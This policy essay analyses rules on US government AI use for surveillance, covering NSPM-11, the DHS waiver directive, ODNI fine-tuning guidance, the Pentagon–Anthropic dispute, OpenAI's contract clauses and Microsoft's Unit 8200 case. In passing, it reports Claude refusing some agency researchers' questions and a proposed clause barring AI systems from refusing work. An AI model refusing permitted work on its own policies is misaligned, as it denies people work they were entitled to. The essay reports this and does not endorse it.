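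Suppose a reviewer has to apply that sentence to the analyst who asked a model for a profile of an American citizen. One profile is hardly "large-scale". It may have been "improper", but the log does not show why she wanted it. If her office runs 10,000 such searches, each log entry will still look harmless on its own.

Existing rules for searching databases are more useful. Under the Defense Department's guidelines, which Feldman describes in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), a search of information about Americans that nobody has yet evaluated must serve the mission, be narrow and have a written justification. The reviewer then has a document to read, although "narrow" is still a matter of opinion. A fuller version might look like this:

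> An analyst may use the model to search the office's databases for a named US person only within an open inquiry that lists her as staff and names that person. Once her searches in one inquiry have returned records about 25 US persons in any 30 days, the model must stop searching until a lawyer outside her chain of command approves further searches in writing. The model may not report a US person's politics, religion or health, whether it finds them in a record or infers them, unless the lawyer has approved that subject in writing. The system records her identity, the inquiry number, the prompt, every tool call, the finished text, the number of US persons returned and any approval. An approval lapses after 90 days. This rule lapses after one year unless the agency head reissues it.

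The numbers are only illustrations, and an agency would set its own after studying how its analysts search.

| Detail | In the rewritten rule | What the reviewer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An analyst on the inquiry's staff | Her login with the staff list |
| Data | Records about US persons in the office's databases | The databases searched with the permitted ones |
| Action | Searching for a named person; reporting politics, religion or health | The prompt, tool calls and finished text with the inquiry file |
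| Threshold | 25 US persons in 30 days | The running count with the limit |
| Approver | A lawyer outside the chain of command | The name on the approval with the list of lawyers |
| Record | Identity, inquiry number, prompt, tool calls, text, count, approval | The log entry with the required fields |
| Expiry | 90 days for an approval, one year for the rule | The date of the search with both dates |

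Suppose the log shows that the analyst ran her search under inquiry 417, that the model returned records about 31 US persons, and that the approval field is empty. The inquiry file names the citizen and lists the analyst as staff, so she was entitled to start the search. But without approval, the model should have stopped at 25 people, so returning records about the last six was a breach. The profile also describes the citizen's politics, which is another breach. The reviewer can reach both findings without defining mass surveillance or guessing the analyst's intent.

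The limit is measured by what the model retrieved, so it also covers an agent that starts with a foreign shipping firm and goes on to retrieve records about Americans.

The rule has two weaknesses. A hundred analysts who each stay just under the limit could together profile a small town, and no single log entry would show it. The agency therefore needs to cap the total number of US persons searched and report the count to someone outside the office. A commander could also open a sham inquiry, and every field would still look valid.

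When rules are precise, people are also tempted to treat anything the drafters left out as permitted. This is one reason to keep the broad ban on mass surveillance above the detailed rule, so that a reviewer who finds a new kind of search can still question it, even if she cannot immediately call it a breach.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Government computer systems for intelligence, military command and similar work, known as national security systems, have separate AI rules from civilian ones. From October 2024 the main document was President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). A framework published with it prohibited some uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by EPIC, an American privacy organisation.

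The framework's list of prohibited uses was fairly concrete. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. They also could not use it to infer someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They could not use it to infer emotions without a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of government staff who had consented. Agencies also had to keep a human involved in the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

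A reviewer could have applied some of these items directly. For example, the case file should show whether an AI system issued the final immigration decision. Other items depended on motive or legality. To prove that an agency tracked someone *solely* because of a protest, an investigator would have to rule out every other reason the agency offered.

President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four "pillars":

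- **Adoption:** agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** agencies should adapt commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers, and may build their own where a commercial product does not suit the mission.
- **Assurance:** systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. No company may be able to disable a system that the military depends on.
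- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders, directors and agency heads remain responsible for compliance at every level of command.

The accountability clause names the actors but gives none of the other six details. It bans only surveillance that is already unauthorised or unlawful, so it does not cover a programme that superiors have authorised and government lawyers consider legal. A reviewer would need another rule to decide whether the analyst's search broke the policy.

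The same memorandum is much more exact about contracts. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but agency heads may set up a process for exceptions. An exception can last no longer than a year, and the agency head must report it personally and in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. Someone who had that report could check compliance in minutes. The White House could have attached similar conditions to surveillance.

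NSPM-11 may have left the detail to a later document. It required the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and an interagency group, the Committee on National Security Systems, to issue a policy for governing AI on these systems within 90 days. The policy has to include reporting requirements and should match the civilian rules as far as is appropriate. It was due by 3 September 2026, as were a classified annex to the memorandum and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It is not publicly clear whether the governance policy has been issued, and its contents are unknown.

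The committee had little time to prepare. Trump re-established it in a second memorandum a week after NSPM-11, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it, and its members include the Pentagon, the intelligence director's office, OMB and the National Security Agency. All of them belong to the executive branch, and the committee works mainly on cybersecurity. The federal transportation department (DOT, 2026) still referred its staff in July to older Pentagon and intelligence-community guidance for AI on national security systems.

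### The argument over NSPM-11

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and for dependence on single vendors. If intelligence officers wait a year for a model that any private customer can already buy, a rival service with fewer procedures may get ahead of them.

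*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* has separate parts by Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Nguyen argues that the memorandum requires both safety and speed, rather than giving up safety for speed. He takes its assurance pillar to mean that agencies test a system before deployment, monitor it while it runs and can cut it off when it goes wrong. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He also supports holding commanders accountable for how their people use AI, as experts from both parties have long argued.

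Clear command responsibility can help a reviewer determine who should have acted. In the MI5 case, the tribunal blamed no individual for more than four years of unlawful retention, and blame would have been hard to assign because the warnings had passed through so many papers and meetings. A rule making one named commander answerable for the system would have left less doubt about who was responsible.

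But it works only against misuse that the commander wants to stop. NSPM-11 makes people accountable to the same chain of command that would issue an improper order, and its text gives no outside body a role in checking. If the missing governance policy appears, one of the first things to look for is whether it gives an outside body that role.

EPIC complains that the memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties but doesn't explain how, and that it removed the framework that did. EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in the accountability clause because constitutional and privacy protections extend to many noncitizens. Executive Order 12333 uses the wider term "United States person", which includes permanent residents. The older order therefore binds an analyst who searches for a green-card holder, but her commander's responsibility for that search is less clear under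 the newer clause.

Nguyen asks whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress has the authority to decide what counts as lawful surveillance, and he wants Congress to write the ban into statute. Horowitz doubts that many people trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use, whatever its wording. That doubt matters more for a short policy, which leaves more to the people applying it. The published text of NSPM-11 sets a clear direction for buying and deploying AI, but an outsider could not use it to show that an agency had broken its surveillance rules.

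### High-impact uses in civilian agencies

OMB memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 governs agencies' use of AI outside national security systems. Like the Biden-era memorandum it replaced, it requires agencies to have risk practices in place before they use certain kinds of AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both administrations' guidance to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

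M-25-21 applies its minimum practices to the high-impact uses that agencies mark in their inventories. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* lists the practices. The agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm and train the staff who operate it. The agency must also provide fail-safes that limit damage, a consistent appeals process and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and OMB told them to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

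These requirements are easier to check than NSPM-11's because most of them produce a document. An auditor can ask for the test report or the impact assessment and see when someone signed it, but cannot easily tell from the document whether the test was any good.

The easiest way for an agency to avoid the minimum practices for high-impact AI is to decide that a use is not high-impact. Agencies make this determination themselves, even for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact. In its updated 2026 inventory, DHS downgraded a Customs and Border Protection tool called "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" in this way. According to FedScoop, DHS gave no reason and erased the risk information it had previously published. For another downgraded system, which searches visa applicants' data, DHS did explain that the output was not a principal basis for any decision. Outsiders can at least dispute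 that explanation. A rule could require a written reason for every downgrade and forbid agencies from removing the earlier entry.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found larger gaps in the guidance on privacy. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 12 experts identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy when using AI, and GAO selected the ten that OMB guidance could reasonably be expected to address. As of January 2026, the guidance fully addressed two of them: improving the skills of federal staff and expanding the use of AI systems with privacy protections. It did not fully address the other eight, though it may have covered some of them in part. It also did not specify the known privacy risks that agencies should consider, such as inferences drawn from combined data. GAO recommended that OMB update the guidance or help agencies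 share methods, and OMB did not comment. The audit examined OMB's guidance, not agencies' practices, so individual agencies may have stricter rules.

European law leaves a similar gap around national security. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The word "exclusively" keeps some shared systems within the Act. If a police force and an intelligence service use the same model, the Act covers the police force's use of it for ordinary criminal work. An outsider has to look to national law for rules on the intelligence service's use.

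### A waiver that covers prohibited uses

Agencies need a written procedure for making exceptions to their own rules. A ban on large-scale tracking, for example, could stop rescuers from using AI to locate thousands of missing people by their phones after a hurricane. Without an exception procedure, staff will either lose time or break the rule without recording it.

DHS added such a procedure when it revised Directive 139-08, its department-wide AI policy, in September 2026. MeriTalk reports that the chief AI officer can now waive "any requirement" of the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". The officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. The waiver must also be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy.

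Under that last condition, the officer can't waive what the law requires but can still waive the protections that DHS policy adds to it. Several of the directive's bans cover conduct that is "unlawful or improper". No waiver can permit the unlawful conduct, but the officer can permit legal conduct that DHS had decided to forbid. The directive also forbids staff to rely on AI output as the sole basis for an arrest, a search or a denial of benefits, and the officer can waive that rule too wherever the law allows it.

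Government-wide policy helps most with civilian high-impact systems. According to a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, M-25-21 lets a chief AI officer waive its minimum practices, but the agency must publish the waiver, track it and report it to OMB. The DHS directive also covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems. For national security systems, the outer limit on a waiver depends on the government-wide policy that NSPM-11 called for, which may not exist yet.

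Critics object mainly to the lack of outside checks. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, says that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He points out that the officer can lift a prohibition without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an end date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that any competent officer could write a justification explaining away a conflict with other policies.

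In September, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, awarded a $125 million contract that illustrates their concern. The services would allow ICE to monitor one million people and identify possible crime and fraud before it happens. The directive still bars improper large-scale monitoring and improper predictions of future behaviour. ICE told FedScoop that it will assess whether any use of AI by the contractor for this work is consistent with the directive. FedScoop reports no waiver for the contract or for anything else. But nobody has to announce a waiver of a prohibited use, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists.

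Bowman's slogan goes a little too far, because an officer who follows the duty to document a waiver leaves later investigators a better record than Helms and Karamessines did. His specific objections are stronger, and the government already answers some of them in other procedures. NSPM-11's contract exceptions have a maximum length and a reporting deadline. When DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove products of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in July 2026, it also set up a stricter procedure for requesting exceptions. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the agency must identify the product and the provision, justify the request and describe how it will reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is separate from the requesting agency, then approves or refuses in writing.

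A safer clause for Directive 139-08 could combine these features:

> The chief AI officer may waive a named requirement for a named system and purpose for up to 90 days. The waiver takes effect only when the chief privacy officer and the head of the civil rights office have approved it in writing. If it lifts a prohibition, the Secretary must also sign. The chief AI officer sends the full waiver to the inspector general and the responsible committees of Congress within seven days, and within 30 days publishes a summary, which may omit classified details. Every log entry made under the waiver includes the waiver's number. A renewal requires the same signatures and a report on how staff used the waiver. In an emergency, the chief AI officer may act alone for 72 hours.

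The waiver number is a small addition that would let an auditor who finds a prohibited search compare the time of the search with the date on the waiver. Otherwise, she would have to ask whether someone had permitted the search, and the agency could produce a waiver afterwards.

A determined Secretary could still get around this clause by replacing a privacy officer who refused to sign. DHS could therefore make a few prohibitions impossible to waive, so that lifting them would require a public change to the directive. Choosing them would be hard, but a ban on targeting people for their lawful political activity is a good candidate, because it is difficult to imagine an emergency that would require such targeting.

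### What "collecting" means when a model learns

A rule can have all seven details and still fail if its key terms do not fit the technology. Under Executive Order 12333, each intelligence agency has its own guidelines, approved by the Attorney General, for collecting, retaining and sharing information about Americans. Feldman, a law student at Yale, argues that these guidelines all assume a database, where information arrives as separate records that staff can label, find and delete. Under the guidelines, an agency generally "collects" information when one of its offices receives it, and the limits on keeping and sharing it apply from then on.

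A model stores what it learns in its weights, the many numbers that determine its answers. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers until they capture patterns in the data. An agency can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on the agency's own files. The model usually keeps no copy of a document it was trained on, but some models memorise passages, especially ones that appear often or contain unusual wording, and repeat them later.

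In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance on how existing rules apply to AI models. Under the guidance, an agency that acquires a commercial model is not considered to have collected its training data, as long as the agency cannot access the data in its original form. But if the agency fine-tunes a model on information that its guidelines cover, it must follow those guidelines, including the applicable rules on searching, retaining and sharing that information. The prompts that people type into that model may also count as searches of the training data.

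Feldman uses the Defense Department's guidelines to show where this fails. They allow the department to keep unevaluated information about Americans for no more than five years. If the department has fine-tuned a model on a million documents and must delete one of them, there is no reliable way to remove that document's influence without retraining, so the department may have to discard the whole model. The rules on sharing require each recipient to need the information. Applied to a model, they could mean that every user must be entitled to see all the training documents, even if the model never reveals any of them. The rules on searching require a narrow query, but a person who types a prompt into a fine-tuned model is not looking up a particular record.

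The old rules still work when a model searches an outside database without changing its own weights, as in the analyst's case, because each tool call is an ordinary search that the database can log. They are harder to apply to the answer the model writes. Suppose it infers from travel records and purchases that the citizen has cancer. No office received a record of his illness, so under the usual definition it is hard to say when the agency collected that fact. A rule that applies only to collection may not cover the most sensitive sentence in the profile.

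Feldman proposes two changes. Agencies would get a safe harbour from the database rules for models that demonstrably do not memorise, pass adversarial testing and filter personal information out of their answers. The Attorney General's guidelines would also distinguish between storing a document and learning from it, and would apply to what users can obtain from the model. The second change would suit reviewers because they can check a model's answers in a log but cannot read a person's file out of its weights. The rewritten surveillance rule similarly forbids the model to *report* someone's health, however the model learned of it.

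The safe harbour is harder to accept. Feldman concedes that none of the technical safeguards is perfect. A filter that removes personal information would also make a model useless for much intelligence work, which is about particular people. Deletion rules do more than prevent disclosure. If an agency gathered data unlawfully and trained a model on it, the agency would keep much of the benefit after deleting the files, even if the model never repeated a name.

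He also overstates the effect of the current guidance in concluding that agencies will be unable to fine-tune models themselves. The guidance restricts only information that the guidelines cover, chiefly information about Americans. His own example of a fine-tuned model, Scale AI's Defense Llama, was trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law and is already running on classified networks. The guidance's current status is also uncertain. It was due for review every six months, but no revision has appeared in public, and NSPM-11 cancelled the guidance "associated" with NSM-25 without listing the documents.

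He is right, though, on the narrower point that buying a finished model creates fewer legal duties than fine-tuning one on data about Americans, so a cautious agency lawyer will prefer to buy. The agency then usually cannot inspect the model's training data, and it depends on the supplier for much of what it knows about how the model behaves.

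## Settling in the contract what the AI company may forbid, see and stop

When an agency buys a model, its contract has to settle whether the company selling it may forbid certain uses, see how the agency uses the model, or suspend the service. A company can have any of these powers without the others. For example, Anthropic could forbid uses of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, but it could not see or stop them.

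A contractual ban can cover conduct that the law permits, such as building profiles of Americans from purchased data. An official who objects to an order can also cite the ban. But the AI company can enforce it only if it learns of a breach. On a classified network, the company usually cannot see the prompts, and an employee who told the company about them could be committing a crime.

A company that can monitor how its tools are used may notice patterns that no single request reveals. If it found that the military analyst's office had run 10,000 profiles of citizens, someone could ask why. On a classified network, only staff with security clearances could look, and they could not freely tell their managers what they found. Often nobody at the company can look at all. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that Bloomberg asked Anthropic's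 chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and that he did not know.

The power to suspend service lets the company stop even misuse ordered by an agency's leaders. On a public cloud, the company can close an account within minutes, but this also cuts off the agency's legitimate work. If the government runs its own copy of the model on a classified network, the company can only withhold the next version.

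### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to prototype military AI tools. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) identifies Anthropic's as an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract outside the main federal procurement rules. The usual rules on disputes don't apply to such an agreement, so the parties have only the remedies they write into it.

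The Pentagon was then content with Anthropic's limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the limits already in force. The disagreement began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

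Hegseth's January instruction made the request a general rule, and officials had 180 days to apply it to the department's AI contracts. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this wording could cover a company's technical filters as well as its contract terms.

Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. It objected to surveillance partly because, Amodei argued, AI changes what surveillance of Americans can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records on millions of people and use a model to turn them into individual profiles far faster than analysts could. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

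Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected to a supplier having a say in operations. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The California court noted that Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop that use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to it.

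On the Pentagon's concern about Anthropic, the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials accountable to the President and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It also argues that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk, even if it means no harm.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.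 The formal decision followed on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two rulings on the same facts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. The California case concerned a law on the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The court ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had punished it for public criticism.

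The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this second law covers manipulation by "any person", and that the majority read it as requiring no hostile intent. The majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even though the company could not access the model after deployment.

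According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority needed to find only that Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. It relied on Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and on Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malice.

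The rulings are compatible as readings of two different statutes, but they disagree about the government's motive. The appeals court found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. Anthropic's years of campaigning for AI safety without being punished support that view. But the California court found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had reached the press. Michael's friendly email of 4 March also fits better with a public punishment than with real fear of sabotage.

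On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

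While the ruling stands, a company that proposes technical limits on its model risks giving the Pentagon grounds to exclude it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials made this argument to the court. They wrote that no company can promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would also be a supply-chain risk.

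### OpenAI's wording, clause by clause

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's announcement and after only a few days of talks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was rushed. On 2 March, after protests from users and from employees of OpenAI and Google, he published new terms on surveillance. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cites an Axios report that the revised agreement was still unsigned the next day. OpenAI has since said that the signed agreement includes its restrictions on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

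*A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces the original excerpts from OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. They allow use for "all lawful purposes" consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", but do not name the protocols. The weapons clause bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. It therefore adds no new limit, but it gives OpenAI a contractual complaint if the Pentagon breaks its own rules on weapons.

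The original surveillance clause covered "private information". According to Axios, that wording left the Pentagon free to use personal data it had bought. Data brokers sell records such as phone locations. The March terms also cover "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, thinks this may improve on current law, which lets intelligence agencies analyse purchased data about Americans.

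The March ban covers only domestic surveillance done "intentionally". *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) applies that word to a real case, in which US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If even 1% of them were American, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, and it could still argue that it had wanted only the foreigners' data. The analyst who asks for a named citizen's profile is plainly acting intentionally. If her agent had reached him through a shipping firm's files, the Pentagon could say that nobody intended to watch him.

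Carson imagines how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might read the clause's ban on "surveillance", "tracking" and "monitoring". The clause cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which "surveillance" means acquiring communications, so searching records the government already holds would not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time, so a single question about who had visited a particular mosque might be allowed. Laperruque points out that the government has used a similar distinction for more than a decade to defend searching intercepted communications for information about Americans.

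On Carson's reading, the analyst could compile her whole profile from purchased travel records without breaching the contract. But the clause covers the "procurement or use" of bought data, and "use" would mean very little if the clause applied only to collection. OpenAI therefore has a reasonable answer to Carson, though no court has ruled on it.

The terms on purchased data use the phrase "The Department understands" to record what the Pentagon takes the ban to mean, rather than simply forbidding the conduct. Carson imagines a lawyer arguing that this wording is weaker than a prohibition. thezvi thinks writing the understanding into the contract could make it enforceable.

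**Intelligence agencies.** Altman says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, cannot use the service unless the parties modify the contract. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force, and whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the department to run searches for it. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers the analyst's office, which does intelligence work but may not be an intelligence agency.

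Plainer wording would settle most of these arguments:

| Published wording | Wording that a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
| "intentionally used" | The ban also covers data about US persons that turns up incidentally, and the system must stop until a named lawyer approves further use |
| "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" | Collecting, buying, searching, combining or summarising records about a US person, even once |
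| "the Department understands" | "The Department shall not" |
| Exclusion of intelligence agencies | The exclusion covers their staff on joint task forces, and work that others do at their request |
| "consistent with applicable laws" | The contract attaches each law and directive in its current edition |

The Pentagon might not accept such wording. thezvi reports, partly from private sources, that the Pentagon's last demand in the talks with Anthropic was the ability to analyse large amounts of public and third-party data about Americans. Anthropic's lawyers also objected to a clause that had the Pentagon oversee the system and keep the ability to override or disable it "as appropriate". The Pentagon could have decided that disabling it was never appropriate. These accounts are hard to verify, but they suggest that both sides knew how much depended on the exact wording.

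### The contract files released in September 2026

The Intercept obtained, through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, more than 400 pages about the four July 2025 agreements and their later amendments. Officials had blacked out much of the text. All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision that lets the companies receive sensitive material, such as briefings on military operations and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, take part in simulated exercises and forecast the risks of future models.

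The OpenAI amendment dated 27 February also places company engineers inside the military to help staff set up and use the system. They may work in combatant commands, which run US operations in a region or field. An engineer there could see more of how people use a model than a company could learn from its filters. But the engineers' job is to make the system useful, and nothing The Intercept quotes requires them to report misuse.

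The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which officials redacted completely. The released files on Google and xAI contain no such section, but their agreements may still have one, because The Intercept was waiting for the classified-network contracts of OpenAI's competitors. The files also include two documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to keep the model's refusals to a minimum. The Pentagon and OpenAI both say these were drafts and that the final contract has no such provision.

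Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that such close collaboration casts doubt on the contractual limits the companies claim to have set. The files don't show whether those limits hold, because a company could work closely with the military and still enforce a ban. They do show that the companies are poor substitutes for an independent auditor. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raises a similar objection to the risk-forecasting clauses, which have companies assess the dangers of products they are selling.

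### Who decides what is lawful

An "any lawful use" clause lets the agency decide what the law allows before anyone outside can object. Tillipman describes the government as the first and often only interpreter of the law at the moment of use. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees usually has to keep working and seek money later. Under an "other transaction" agreement, it has only the dispute procedure it negotiated.

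Such a question can stay open for years, as it has with purchased data. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant for a form of electronic location tracking. Laperruque writes that since then the executive branch has never publicly explained how its purchases of commercial data comply with the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has ruled on them. An agency's lawyers may have a good answer, but the supplier and the public have to trust an answer they haven't seen. He also describes secret Justice Department opinions from 2001 that approved dragnet surveillance of Americans. Officials treated those opinions as law for years before the department withdrew them as unsound.

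But if Anthropic or OpenAI could decide what the Fourth Amendment allows, unelected executives would be settling public law, and two suppliers might settle it differently. Altman has not resolved this problem. According to thezvi, he has said both that OpenAI does not interpret the law for the Pentagon and that it would refuse unconstitutional orders.

A contract can reduce the problem without giving the company the final decision. It could require the agency to put its legal basis for a disputed use in writing and show it to the company's cleared lawyers and the inspector general before the use begins, so that the company has time to object. Defining banned conduct by what the system does would also help. For example, a ban on assembling profiles from purchased location data would apply even if the agency thought the profiles were lawful.

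Companies have less chance of winning such terms when the Pentagon can easily replace them. The May 2026 agreements with eight companies allow "lawful operational use". Michael told reporters that by September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved away from Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called dependence on one model a mistake, and for the military it was, because any supplier can fall behind. But having several interchangeable suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining power. Altman told his staff in March that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

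The same rule may spread to civilian agencies. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed a clause that would allow the use of AI for any lawful government purpose and bar AI systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies.

### Reliability against an outside check

NSPM-11's ban on companies disabling military systems also covers altering them without the government's approval. The operational argument for the ban is that people may die if a company switches off a model during a battle while a unit is using it to plan evacuations, even if the company's complaint concerned an unrelated office. In his memorandum on Anthropic, Michael warned of a supplier disabling or changing a model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

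The Pentagon already had most of this protection against Anthropic, which could not access its models once they were deployed. The California court found that the company can change a model's behaviour only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Anthropic could still build unwanted behaviour into a model during training, and that was the risk the appeals court took seriously. Testing should find much of this behaviour, though no test covers every situation.

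OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the memorandum. OpenAI says it updates its own filters, and a new filter can change what the system will do, so NSPM-11 may require the government to approve each update. If it does, the filters would provide little outside check, because officials could refuse an update that blocked what they wanted. Tillipman also asks whether the filter or the "any lawful use" clause prevails if a filter blocks a lawful use. The published terms do not answer that question.

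A company that cannot stop service cannot provide the kind of check that the chief postal inspector did when he ended the CIA's mail opening in New York. It can only decline to supply the next model, and even that may take months. According to Tillipman, The Washington Post reported that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

Whether the company may interrupt the government's use of its AI should depend on the task. The government has good reason to insist that no supplier can interrupt an operation already under way. But a search of records about Americans can usually wait a few hours, so the contract could allow the company to pause that function alone. The company would have to notify the agency head and the inspector general at once. The agency head could restart the search by signing a written order, so the government would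 keep the final decision but would have to make it openly.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft provides a rare public example of a company cutting off a military customer, in Israel. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. An earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people, but after the report the company hired outside lawyers to look again.

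On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company kept providing other services to the ministry, including cybersecurity, which let it act on the report without dropping the customer.

Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so it did not read the unit's files. Its reviewers instead examined the company's own business records, including records of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services. These records supported parts of the Guardian's account. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information Microsoft could not access.

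Microsoft had a written ban and could enforce it, but acted only after journalists told it where to look. By then the unit had reportedly begun moving its data elsewhere. Enforcement also depended on Microsoft running the servers. If the ministry had kept the recordings on its own classified machines, Microsoft would have had no storage records to check and no service to switch off.

### Clauses that let someone check

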